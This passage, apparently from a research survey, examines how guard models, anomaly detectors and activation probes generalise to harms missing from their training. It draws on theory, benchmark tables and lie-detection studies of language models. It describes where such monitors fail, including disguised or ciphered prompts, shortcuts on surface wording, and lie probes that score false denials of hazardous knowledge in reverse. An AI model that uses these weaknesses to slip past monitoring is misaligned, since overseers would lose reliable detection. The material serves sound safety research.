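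The theorem applies to uniform learning in collections so rich that arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be divided in any way. A second result also covers non-uniform learning. In its example, the familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a tiny gap that contains the only unfamiliar input. A finite sample from the full range would probably have missed the gap anyway, so the learner cannot detect it. Any point the learner accepts might be the unfamiliar one, but if it accepts few points, it rejects many familiar inputs. For some pair without overlap, the error is therefore at least α(1 − α), or 9% when α is 10%. The result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

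Detection is easier to guarantee if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside one. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as examples accumulate, the balls cover nearly all the familiar ones. A similar method works without a gap if the density of unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly. The density is zero at any familiar input, so it stays low nearby, and a small ball around that input contains few unfamiliar ones.

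| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Gap larger than τ | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| Smooth density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| Familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes (two or more dimensions) | Impossible | Impossible |
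| The same, and their probability is not concentrated on edges or points | Possible | Impossible |

Even the positive results can require enormous amounts of data. For the case with a gap, the proof divides a region of diameter L into fewer than (2√k × L/τ)^k small cubes, where k is the number of dimensions, and requires enough examples to reach every cube that matters. If L is ten times τ, the upper limit is 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10^18 in ten. The activations of a large language model have thousands of dimensions. Far fewer examples may be enough for real data, which tend to fill only a small part of such a space, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

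The negative results describe the worst case, in which an opponent can choose the pair that is hardest for the learner. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data have helpful properties and are closer to an average case. That is plausible for accidental harms, but less so for harms caused by people who search for inputs that a detector will accept.

### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful inputs

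Even a perfect anomaly detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else, can miss risks absent from its training data and can flag harmless inputs. Suppose 1,000 messages include eight harmful ones of a kind missing from the training data. Five are worded in unfamiliar ways, and three read like ordinary office mail. Another 100 messages are harmless but unfamiliar, perhaps because they mention a new product or use a language the training data lacked. The detector flags 105 messages, of which five are harmful, for a precision of 4.8%. It misses the other three harmful messages.

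The three ordinary-looking messages are also the hardest to recognise as new. Fang and colleagues distinguish far cases, in which new inputs differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, from near cases, in which they are similar. For a detector trained on photographs of objects, handwritten digits are a far case and photographs of other objects are a near case. Far cases are learnable under suitable conditions. In near cases, the new inputs may overlap with the familiar ones, and the paper leaves open when detection can be learned. The request to hide high "haircuts" in an asset valuation is a near case for a detector trained on many harmless financial questions.

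A detector can still classify an unfamiliar input correctly. *GradPCA* describes the practical aim as finding inputs on which a model is likely to fail, which is different from finding inputs that are unlikely under the training distribution. A guard model trained without any fraud requests may still flag one correctly because the request resembles other harms in its training data. Sending every unfamiliar message to a reviewer would waste time on cases the model could handle.

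Unlabelled traffic can help a developer find where unfamiliar inputs lie, by comparing a sample of everything the detector receives in use with a sample of familiar inputs. Ben-David and colleagues note that learning from both samples differs from learning from familiar inputs alone. The traffic still does not show which unfamiliar inputs are harmful, because it is the same in worlds A and B.

### A bound on the error after a change in the data

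One well-known theorem deals with the error in the harm labels themselves. Shai Ben-David, who also co-wrote the two papers on learning from positive examples, proved it with John Blitzer and others in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let S, the source, be the distribution from which the training data come, and let T, the target, be the distribution that the detector meets later. For any detector h in a set H:

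error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the source error, which developers can measure with an ordinary test on held-out data. The second, d(S, T), is a distance between the two distributions. Any two detectors in H disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of detectors. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled examples. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one detector in H can reach. Measuring λ requires labels from the target.

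The proof uses g, the detector whose error rates on S and T sum to λ. On T, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. They disagree on T at a rate at most d(S, T) higher than on S, and on S they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error rate of h on T is therefore at most its error rate on S plus d(S, T) plus λ.

The weapons detector illustrates the bound's uses and limits. Suppose half the source texts are weapons requests and half are plain texts. In the target, requests for a new harm replace the weapons requests. The source error is zero in every row.

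| New harm | What the detectors in H can use | d(S, T) | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Weapons wording and fraud wording, as separate features | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fraud | A single feature that responds to both harms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copyright violation | The same single feature, which does not respond to copyright | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, detectors with fraud weights of 6 and −2 agree on every source text and disagree on every fraud request, which make up half of the target. H contains a detector that catches fraud, so λ is zero, but the training data give no reason to choose it. The bound of 0.5 allows a detector to miss every fraud request, and the one with a fraud weight of 0 does. In the second row, the detector cannot distinguish the fraud requests from the weapons requests, and the bound guarantees that it catches them. In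 the third row, no detector in H can separate copyright violations from plain text, so λ rises as well.

Suppose the target lies entirely in U, the region without training examples, and H contains one detector that is perfect in world A and another that is perfect in world B. These two detectors agree on all the source data and disagree on all of U, so the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. The bound is therefore uninformative when the new risk shares nothing with the old ones. A large bound does not show that the detector will fail, since it is only an upper limit.

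### What could supply the missing information

Pretraining on broad text is one candidate. A guard model's safety data may contain nothing about fraud, but its base model was probably trained on court reports and warnings about scams. If this gave it an internal feature that responds to both fraud and weapons requests, the detector is in the second row of the table. This assumes that whatever separates harmful from harmless text for the old risks also does so for the new one, which labelled examples of the old risks cannot confirm. In the held-out category test of the lightweight guardrail, the assumption roughly held for fraud but much less for copyright. It is weakest for rules that apply only in one place. Most text on the internet treats a question about buying shares as harmless, so pretraining will not reveal that a particular bank forbids its chatbot to answer such questions.

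A written policy can supply that information, because it differs between the two worlds: in world A it forbids the inputs in U, and in world B it allows them. A detector that reads the policy can therefore flag different shares of U, f_A and f_B, and the earlier sum becomes:

miss rate in A + false-positive rate in B = 1 − (f_A − f_B)

The sum falls only to the extent that the detector's verdicts change with the policy. In the *LPG* test, DynaGuard-8B dropped only 36% of its flags on violations when the rule was removed. A detector that flagged every violation and dropped the same share would have a sum of 0.64. The policy also has to mention the harm. Under a general clause against "other serious harm", what the detector counts as harm depends on its pretraining.

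Developers can also assume some form of separation. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a suitably trained network's internal representation may have a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs even if the raw inputs have none. Such a gap helps a detector recognise new inputs, but recognising harmful ones requires a gap between harmful and harmless texts, with unseen harms on the same side as known ones. Llorente-Saguer's results with a single direction suggest that many harms lie on one side, although his tests did not hold back any category of harm. A wide gap between known harms and harmless text does not show which side an unseen harm will fall on.

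## How much do guard models lose on risks outside their training policy?

Many guard models read a written policy along with each message, so in principle an operator can swap in a new policy without retraining them. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested this on five guards from Meta, Google and IBM. All five caught a smaller share of harmful prompts under an unfamiliar policy than under a familiar one. The general-purpose models they were built from often did better.

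### Guards compared with their base models

The familiar policy was a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, similar to the lists behind many current guards. Two sets of prompts, Aegis 2.0 and AILuminate, follow this policy. A third set, Do-Not-Answer, includes familiar harms such as illegal activity and others that the MLCommons list lacks, such as leaks of government information or users treating a chatbot as a human. The unfamiliar set has 2,333 prompts about financial services and is an updated version of the Bloomberg data that Gehrmann and colleagues used. For each set, the researchers replaced the definitions in the guard's usual instructions with the matching policy.

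Each cell in the table shows the guard's score, then its base model's score. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Guard | F1, Aegis | F1, finance | Recall, Aegis | Recall, Do-Not-Answer | Recall, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.43 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.83 |
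| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.49 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.80 |

Llama Guard 3 8B falls from an F1 of 0.77 on Aegis to 0.65 on finance, while its base model falls from 0.83 to 0.81. The two sets may have different shares of harmful prompts, which alone would change F1. For example, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.84 when half the prompts are harmful and 0.76 when a quarter are.

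Recall does not depend on that share. From Aegis to the financial prompts, the guards' recall falls by 18 points on average and the base models' by 8. The financial prompts therefore seem harder for any model, and roughly 10 points of the guards' loss are specific to them as guards.

Some of the gap between guards and base models arises because guards need stronger evidence to flag a prompt. Even on Aegis, four of the five guards have lower recall than their base models, and all but Granite Guardian have higher precision. But on finance, Llama Guard 3 8B misses 45% of the harmful prompts, compared with 17% for its base model, even though their precision is almost the same (0.80 and 0.79). ShieldGemma 9B has lower precision and recall than its base model. ShieldGemma 2B may just have a higher threshold for flagging, since its precision is 1.00, compared with 0.93 for its base model.

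The smallest base model, Llama 3.2 1B, is a poor baseline because it flags almost everything. On finance, its recall is 0.98 and its precision is 0.38. It scores 0.95 on Do-Not-Answer for the same reason, since every prompt there is harmful and false alarms are impossible. Its guard, Llama Guard 3 1B, has a higher F1 on finance. The general-purpose model has the higher F1 on finance in the other four pairs, though Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models consistently beat guards on unfamiliar policies.

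They also tested whether the models could name the category that a harmful prompt violated. The guards showed no general loss on this task. From Aegis to finance, category F1 rose slightly for Llama Guard 3 8B (0.51 to 0.53) and Granite Guardian (0.24 to 0.25), barely changed for ShieldGemma 9B (0.63 to 0.62), and fell for the two smaller guards. On finance, four of the five guards named categories better than their base models did. The right category may be easier to pick on finance because its policy has eight categories, while the Aegis policy has twelve.

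The models in each pair differ in their prompts as well as in guard training. The base models received a general instruction with the whole policy, while ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian judged one category at a time. The label "familiar" is also approximate, because ShieldGemma's training covered four kinds of harm, so parts of the Aegis policy are new to it too.

### Fine-tuning one model on one policy

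A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small general-purpose models, each on 24,096 Aegis prompts, all with the same 12-category policy. They then repeated the training with their own method, Augmented Policy Training.

| Model | Aegis F1 | Aegis recall | Do-Not-Answer recall | Finance precision | Finance recall | Finance F1 | Finance category F1 |
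|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned on Aegis | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned on Aegis | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

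Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Llama model's F1 on Aegis from 0.72 to 0.87 but cut its recall on Do-Not-Answer from 0.95 to 0.62. On finance, its recall fell from 0.98 to 0.55, but its F1 rose because the original model flagged nearly everything and the fine-tuned one raised almost no false alarms. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would still prefer the fine-tuned version.

The Gemma results are easier to interpret because that model was already selective before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered its recall by 3 points on Aegis, 10 on Do-Not-Answer and 11 on finance. It also raised the model's F1 by 5 points on the policy it trained on and lowered it by 6 on the unfamiliar one.

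Llama's category F1 on finance fell from 0.19 to 0.02. This looks like the steepest loss, but part of it may arise because the policies number their categories differently. The models answer with category codes, and S5 means controlled substances in the Aegis policy, specialised advice in AILuminate and financial misconduct in the finance policy. A model that has memorised the Aegis codes will give wrong answers even when it detects the harm. Category scores on AILuminate fit this explanation. Many of its harms resemble those in Aegis, yet the fine-tuned Llama model scored only 0.16, and Gemma fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

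Image guards can overfit to a policy too. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) defined five policy levels, trained models on each level and scored every model on all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on the first level, a model labelled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four. Training on the fifth level severely lowered scores on the first two. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy labelled ones, reduced the problem, but the models still depended heavily on their training policy.

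### Augmented Policy Training

If every training example carries the same policy, a model can learn the labels without reading the policy at all. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the original Aegis examples and added an altered copy of each one, following these steps:

1. For a harmful prompt, they deleted between one and five randomly chosen categories from the policy, always leaving at least one that the prompt violates. They renumbered the remaining categories. The label stays "unsafe", but the category code may change. For example, a question about injecting drugs violates S5 in the full policy and S3 after the deletion of sexual content and weapons. This step produced 12,206 copies.
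2. For a safe prompt, they asked the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to edit the policy so that the prompt would break it. Claude tightened an existing definition in 2,964 cases and wrote a new category in 4,788. The label changes to "unsafe". "List of perverse words to call someone" is safe under the original policy but breaks a harassment rule that now forbids supplying lists of insults.
3. Some safe prompts are so ordinary that no sensible rule would forbid them. For these, the team deleted random categories and kept the label "safe", which gave another 4,138 copies.
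4. They trained the model on the originals and the copies together, 48,192 examples in all.

After the second step, the same prompt appears once labeled safe and once labeled unsafe, with only the policy changed. The model has to use the policy text to fit both labels, which the two-worlds argument shows is necessary.

For the Llama model, the method raised recall on finance from 0.55 to 0.78 at a precision of 0.90, and recall on Do-Not-Answer from 0.62 to 0.78. Its F1 on finance is 0.83, which is well above that of Llama Guard 3 8B and equal to that of Granite Guardian 8B, both far larger models. Granite Guardian's base model scores higher, at 0.86, without any guard training.

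Duplicating the Aegis examples lowered recall on finance to 0.51. Category deletion alone raised it to 0.64. Guideline editing alone produced a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.50, probably because every edited policy in that training set came with an "unsafe" label, so the model could treat any unfamiliar policy as a sign of harm. Category deletion supplies altered policies with "safe" labels, and combining the two techniques gave the best result.

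Gemma benefited much less. Its recall on Do-Not-Answer dropped to 0.57, below both the ordinary fine-tuned version (0.64) and the original model (0.74). On finance, recall rose to 0.81 but precision fell to 0.80, so F1 was about the same as before any training. The method did raise Gemma's category F1 on finance to 0.34.

Finance also played some part in the models' development. The instructions to Claude listed financial services among several fields to consider when inventing categories, and the team validated the models on 800 financial prompts during development. About 30% of the new categories concerned manipulation, about 10% deception and about 10% impersonation. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on more kinds of harm, as well as from closer reading of the policy. Such gains are still useful to operators, but they are weaker evidence that a guard will apply a rule unlike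 any in its training.

In two further tests of the Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning sharply reduced recall on one unfamiliar policy but barely changed it on another. On AIR-BENCH, a set of 4,395 harmful prompts based on regulations and company policies, recall fell from 0.90 to 0.60 after ordinary fine-tuning and recovered to 0.77 with the new method. On 900 prompts about medical ethics, recall fell only from 0.95 to 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the new method raised it to 0.99. Neither set contains harmless prompts, so the scores do not measure false alarms.

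The method also doesn't teach a model to stop flagging content when an operator removes the rule against it. It only changes labels from safe to unsafe, because the team judged the opposite edit too error-prone to automate. A harmful prompt often violates several categories, and an editor would have to rewrite all of those categories to make the prompt safe.

*UniGuard* (2026) describes another attempt to train a guard on policies, this time a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Adding examples from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a test of policy compliance, raised the guard's score on that test from 64.78 to 70.26. The gains were minor on DynaBench and on ATBench, which tests monitors of AI agents. The larger gain on PolicyGuardBench is to be expected, because the added policies came from the same domain as the test.

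### Specialist vocabulary and specialist rules

*ExpGuard* mostly tests how technical language affects guard models, not how unfamiliar rules do. Its prompts use terms from finance, medicine and law, but its harm categories are general ones such as fraud, privacy violations and unqualified professional advice.

Some guards handle specialist prompts well. Choi and colleagues found that WildGuard, a general guard model, reached an F1 of 84.4% on these prompts and averaged 84.2% on six public sets. Llama Guard 3 fell from 78.9% on the public sets to 71.1% on the specialist prompts, and ShieldGemma fell from 68.4% to 17.3%.

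ShieldGemma's poor result is largely due to its default threshold. At that threshold, it missed 99.0% of the harmful financial prompts and raised no false alarms. With the threshold set to allow a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 62.3% of the harmful prompts. The model's scores therefore separated many harmful prompts from harmless ones, but nearly all the scores were below the default threshold.

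Choi and colleagues trained their own guard with and without the 19,907 examples from the three specialist fields. Leaving them out cut F1 from 93.3% to 85.3% on specialist prompts, but only from 92.7% to 92.0% on chatbot replies. Judging replies may take less specialist knowledge because they spell out a procedure that the prompt only names. The 8-point loss on prompts may also partly reflect writing style, because the same process generated the training and test prompts. GPT-4o wrote the harmful ones from lists of technical terms, and the harmless ones came from Wikipedia articles.

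Another of their results suggests that some guards react to how a prompt is written and miss the request itself. Llama Guard 3 and two versions of Aegis Guard sometimes caught more of the harmful specialist prompts after the team disguised them with methods such as a cipher. The researchers hypothesise that the guards detected the disguise without understanding the original request.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested rules as well as vocabulary. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 laws, industry codes and company policies. They used language models with weak safety training to write texts that break each rule, then changed each text as little as possible to make it harmless. About half of the texts are harmful, so F1 is easier to compare between fields here than in the study of financial prompts. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of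 66.7%.

The table gives F1 and then recall, in per cent, for four of the 19 guards tested. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guard | Cybersecurity | Finance | Code generation | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 88.0 / 86.2 | 64.6 / 82.8 | 51.0 / 36.0 | 64.4 / 60.2 | 47.8 / 53.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.5 / 75.9 | 58.5 / 60.6 | 39.0 / 29.0 | 6.0 / 3.4 | 5.3 / 3.8 |
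| WildGuard | 80.2 / 86.2 | 86.5 / 77.1 | 55.0 / 50.3 | 66.4 / 90.2 | 56.6 / 72.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 85.0 / 90.0 | 90.4 / 86.0 | 63.8 / 54.6 | 78.2 / 87.8 | 67.9 / 79.3 |

All four guards do well on cybersecurity, a standard concern of safety training. Scores are lowest on code generation, where the harm may be an insecure programming pattern, and on the EU AI Act, which bans practices such as subliminal manipulation. The best F1 that any of the 19 guards reached was 64.0% on code and 67.9% on the Act, about what a guard would score by flagging everything.

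Finance is among the better fields for WildGuard and Granite Guardian, although the guards in Liu and colleagues' study did poorly on it. Differences in the rules probably explain much of this gap. The finance part of *POLY-GUARD* concentrates on fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering, which resemble crimes in general taxonomies. The Bloomberg set also includes duties peculiar to financial firms, such as impartiality. On this set, the seven models with a published breakdown missed an average of 57% of impartiality violations, but only 20% of prompts about misconduct. Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to hurt a guard's performance less than unfamiliar rules do.

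Averages across fields can also mislead readers about which guards work. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang et al.) reports that Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 0.485 to 0.423, and takes this as evidence that smaller guards can be as good as larger ones. However, the 1B model's recall is between 44% and 53% in every field, and its scores imply a precision of about 50% in each, which is what random guessing would achieve on a test set that is half harmful. The 8B model had a higher F1 than the 1B model on cybersecurity and social media but a much lower one on code, where it caught 7.5% of the harmful texts.

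### Is absence from training the reason?

The clearest evidence comes from the Llama model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on Aegis, because its safety training data are known. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model missed in several categories, grouped by whether the Aegis policy covers a similar harm.

| Similar harm in the Aegis policy | Missed | No close match in the Aegis policy | Missed |
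|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 3% | Financial impartiality | 92% |
| Adult content | 11% | Leaks of sensitive information | 87% |
| Inappropriate language | 11% | Confidential disclosure | 74% |
| Personal data in finance | 17% | Misleading information | 72% |
| Hate speech | 25% | Treating a chatbot as a human | 62% |

The pattern is what one would expect if the model missed these risks because they were absent from its training data, but there are exceptions. The model missed 48% of the personal-privacy prompts in Do-Not-Answer, although Aegis has a privacy category, and only 14% of the prompts asking for unsafe or unethical advice, although Aegis has no category by that name. With Augmented Policy Training, misses fell to 45% on financial impartiality and 50% on confidential disclosure, so a large part of the problem remained.

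Some of the unfamiliar categories are also hard for models without guard training. The general-purpose Llama 8B model missed 61% of the prompts about misleading information and 46% of those about leaks of sensitive information. Many of these prompts may look harmless without context or may be debatable.

Gaps in the taxonomy explain Llama Guard 3 8B's misses less well. It missed 74% of the hate speech prompts and 71% of the adult content prompts in Do-Not-Answer, while the general-purpose 8B model missed 9% and 0%. The two models differ most on these categories, yet the guard's taxonomy, the MLCommons list, covers both. The guard may have a higher threshold for explicit material than Do-Not-Answer does.

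The *POLY-GUARD* results are also mixed. On rules from Instagram, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The first version's low misinformation score is unsurprising because misinformation was not among its six categories. But Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4% of the GDPR violations despite having a privacy category, while Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2%. This suggests that a category in a taxonomy can be much narrower than the law on the same subject.

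Kang and colleagues also found that the average guard scored 0.715 on hate speech on Instagram and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. They suggest that developers had underrepresented some risks in the guards' training sets, which is plausible, but they did not measure what those sets contained.

Low recall on a category does not necessarily mean that the category was missing from a guard's training policy. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) scored 14 guards on 79,331 texts in eight categories. Average recall was highest on suicide and self-harm (78%) and violence (71%), and lowest on threats (43%), although threats are a familiar risk and Aegis has a category for them.

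The source of the texts is a likelier explanation. The self-harm examples all come from BeaverTails, which has human labels, while most of the threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments with automatic toxicity scores. Harsh and colleagues labelled each fragment by averaging its own score with that of its continuation, but showed the guards only the fragment. A harmless fragment with a toxic continuation could therefore be labelled unsafe, and a guard that passed it would be marked as having missed it. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the harmful texts from HarmBench, a set of deliberately harmful requests, and 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts.

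A missing category matters more for the benchmark's three small classifiers, which have narrower purposes. MetaHateBERT, a hate speech detector, caught 3.6% of the violent texts and 4.6% of those about suicide and self-harm. EthicalEye, a toxicity detector, caught 92.3% of the profanity, more than any other model, but only 18.6% of the violence. MetaHateBERT also caught only 20.2% of the hate speech, which shows that a detector can fail even on the harm it was trained to detect when the text comes from a different source.

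The small loss on fraud in the held-out category test of *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* cannot be due to a change in prompt source or labelling rules, because both stayed the same. With the financial prompts from Bloomberg, the topic, wording and rules all changed at once. The larger losses there are closer to what an operator in a new field would experience, but they do not show how much is due to the missing topic alone.

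## Do detectors that read a model's internal activations do better?

A probe reads a language model's internal activations, so it can in principle use everything the model has learned about harm. Probes trained on small or uniform datasets have failed badly on unfamiliar cases, but some trained on large, varied datasets have done much better. Researchers testing probes that detect lies also have trouble establishing whether the models were lying at all.

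### How developers train a probe

Each layer of a language model turns every word-piece of a text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers first used probes to find out what information those numbers contain, as Kramár and colleagues recount, and later adapted them to monitor models for danger. The usual recipe for a probe that detects harmful requests has four steps:

1. Run labelled harmful and harmless requests through the language model without changing the model.
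2. Record one hidden state, h, for each request. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used the last layer's hidden state at the last word-piece, which can contain information from the whole request.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the hidden states, with weights and a bias like those of the two-feature weapons detector: score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.
4. Set a threshold, for example one that flags 1% of ordinary requests.

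A detector that reads activations gets thousands of features from the language model instead of two. Some of these features may respond to harm in general, which could help the detector recognize new kinds of harm. Similarly, when a model says something false, its activations may contain a trace of the contradiction, whatever the subject.

The models seem to contain the information needed to recognize harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three small models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the requests in each of four collections. This doesn't show that the probe learns to use that information from its training examples.

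### Probes for harmful requests

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources. The team then tested them on two new harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and a new harmless one, Dolly. The table shows results for four of the 14 probes, in per cent.

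| Model | Harmful training data | Accuracy, same sources | Dolly wrongly flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

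Three follow-up studies examined what the probes had learned. The first used naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, mostly above 95%. A probe's high score on familiar data is therefore no evidence that it responds to anything more than words and short phrases.

In the second study, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had classified the original requests almost perfectly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful.

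For the third study, GPT-4o rephrased those harmless versions to change their structure as well. The probes' accuracy on them rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because probes on other layers and with other kinds of classifier failed in the same way. But all those probes were trained on similar data, which contained few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Dou and colleagues included such requests in the training data for their financial guard model, and doing so might help a probe too. The harmless rewrites are also odd. For instance, the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes".

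The format of the data is another explanation for the low scores on HarmBench. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe could separate the two by treating questions as harmful, a form of shortcut learning. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so that rule would classify nearly everything in them as harmless. Many of their harms are familiar, so the test measures the effect of a change in format more than the ability to detect unseen kinds of harm.

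Accuracy on HarmBench is also hard to interpret, because every prompt in the set is harmful and accuracy is therefore just recall at one threshold. A recall of 0% could mean that the probe no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but needs a lower threshold, like ShieldGemma on the specialist financial prompts. In a lie-detection study, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), for example, a probe ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

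A shifted threshold probably does not explain all of the failure on HarmBench. In nine of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless texts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of HarmBench but cause more false alarms on Dolly. The first probe in the table flagged 10.2% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench, so its AUROC on those two collections is at most 0.898, though the published figures do not give the exact value.

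Other probes for harmful requests have generalized much better to new data. Llorente-Saguer's single-direction probe still detected most harmful prompts when the test data included new sources. To test how much their cyberattack probes depended on the conditions in the training data, Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on agent activity with simulated tool responses and scored it on activity in which the tools really ran. Its AUROC, computed only over low false-positive rates, was just 0.012 lower than that of a probe trained on real tool use. However, both kinds of activity came from the same synthetic campaign. Adding training data from actual deployments and outside vendors improved all three of their probes on held-out data from those sources.

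### Different kinds of lie

Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the model makes but believes to be false. A common way to train a lie probe is to pair each factual statement with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can only distinguish them by the effect of the instruction.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such probes on ten datasets of lies by Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on the test dataset itself had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain enough information to detect most of these lies. But a standard probe trained on a general instruction to deceive averaged 0.689. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which the model lied about facts under pressure.

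Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of lie, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Among 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Collecting more kinds of lie may therefore help more than collecting lies about more subjects. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

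The higher figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the probes. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice was partly reliable. They advise organisations to match probes to the kind of deception they most fear. That helps with a known threat, but nobody knows which probe to choose for an unseen kind of lie.

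Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, lets researchers compare very different lies. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models in seven settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on outright fabrications and scored them on four of these settings. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe on Mistral Small at two depths in the network. The last column is for a probe that was trained on half of the same dataset and reads the deeper layer after a follow-up question about deception.

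| What the model lies about | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the fabrication probe nearly always gave honest answers higher scores than lies. Changing the threshold cannot correct this, but reversing the scores would. A developer without labelled lies of this kind would not know to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents fabrications in the opposite way to false denials of hazardous knowledge.

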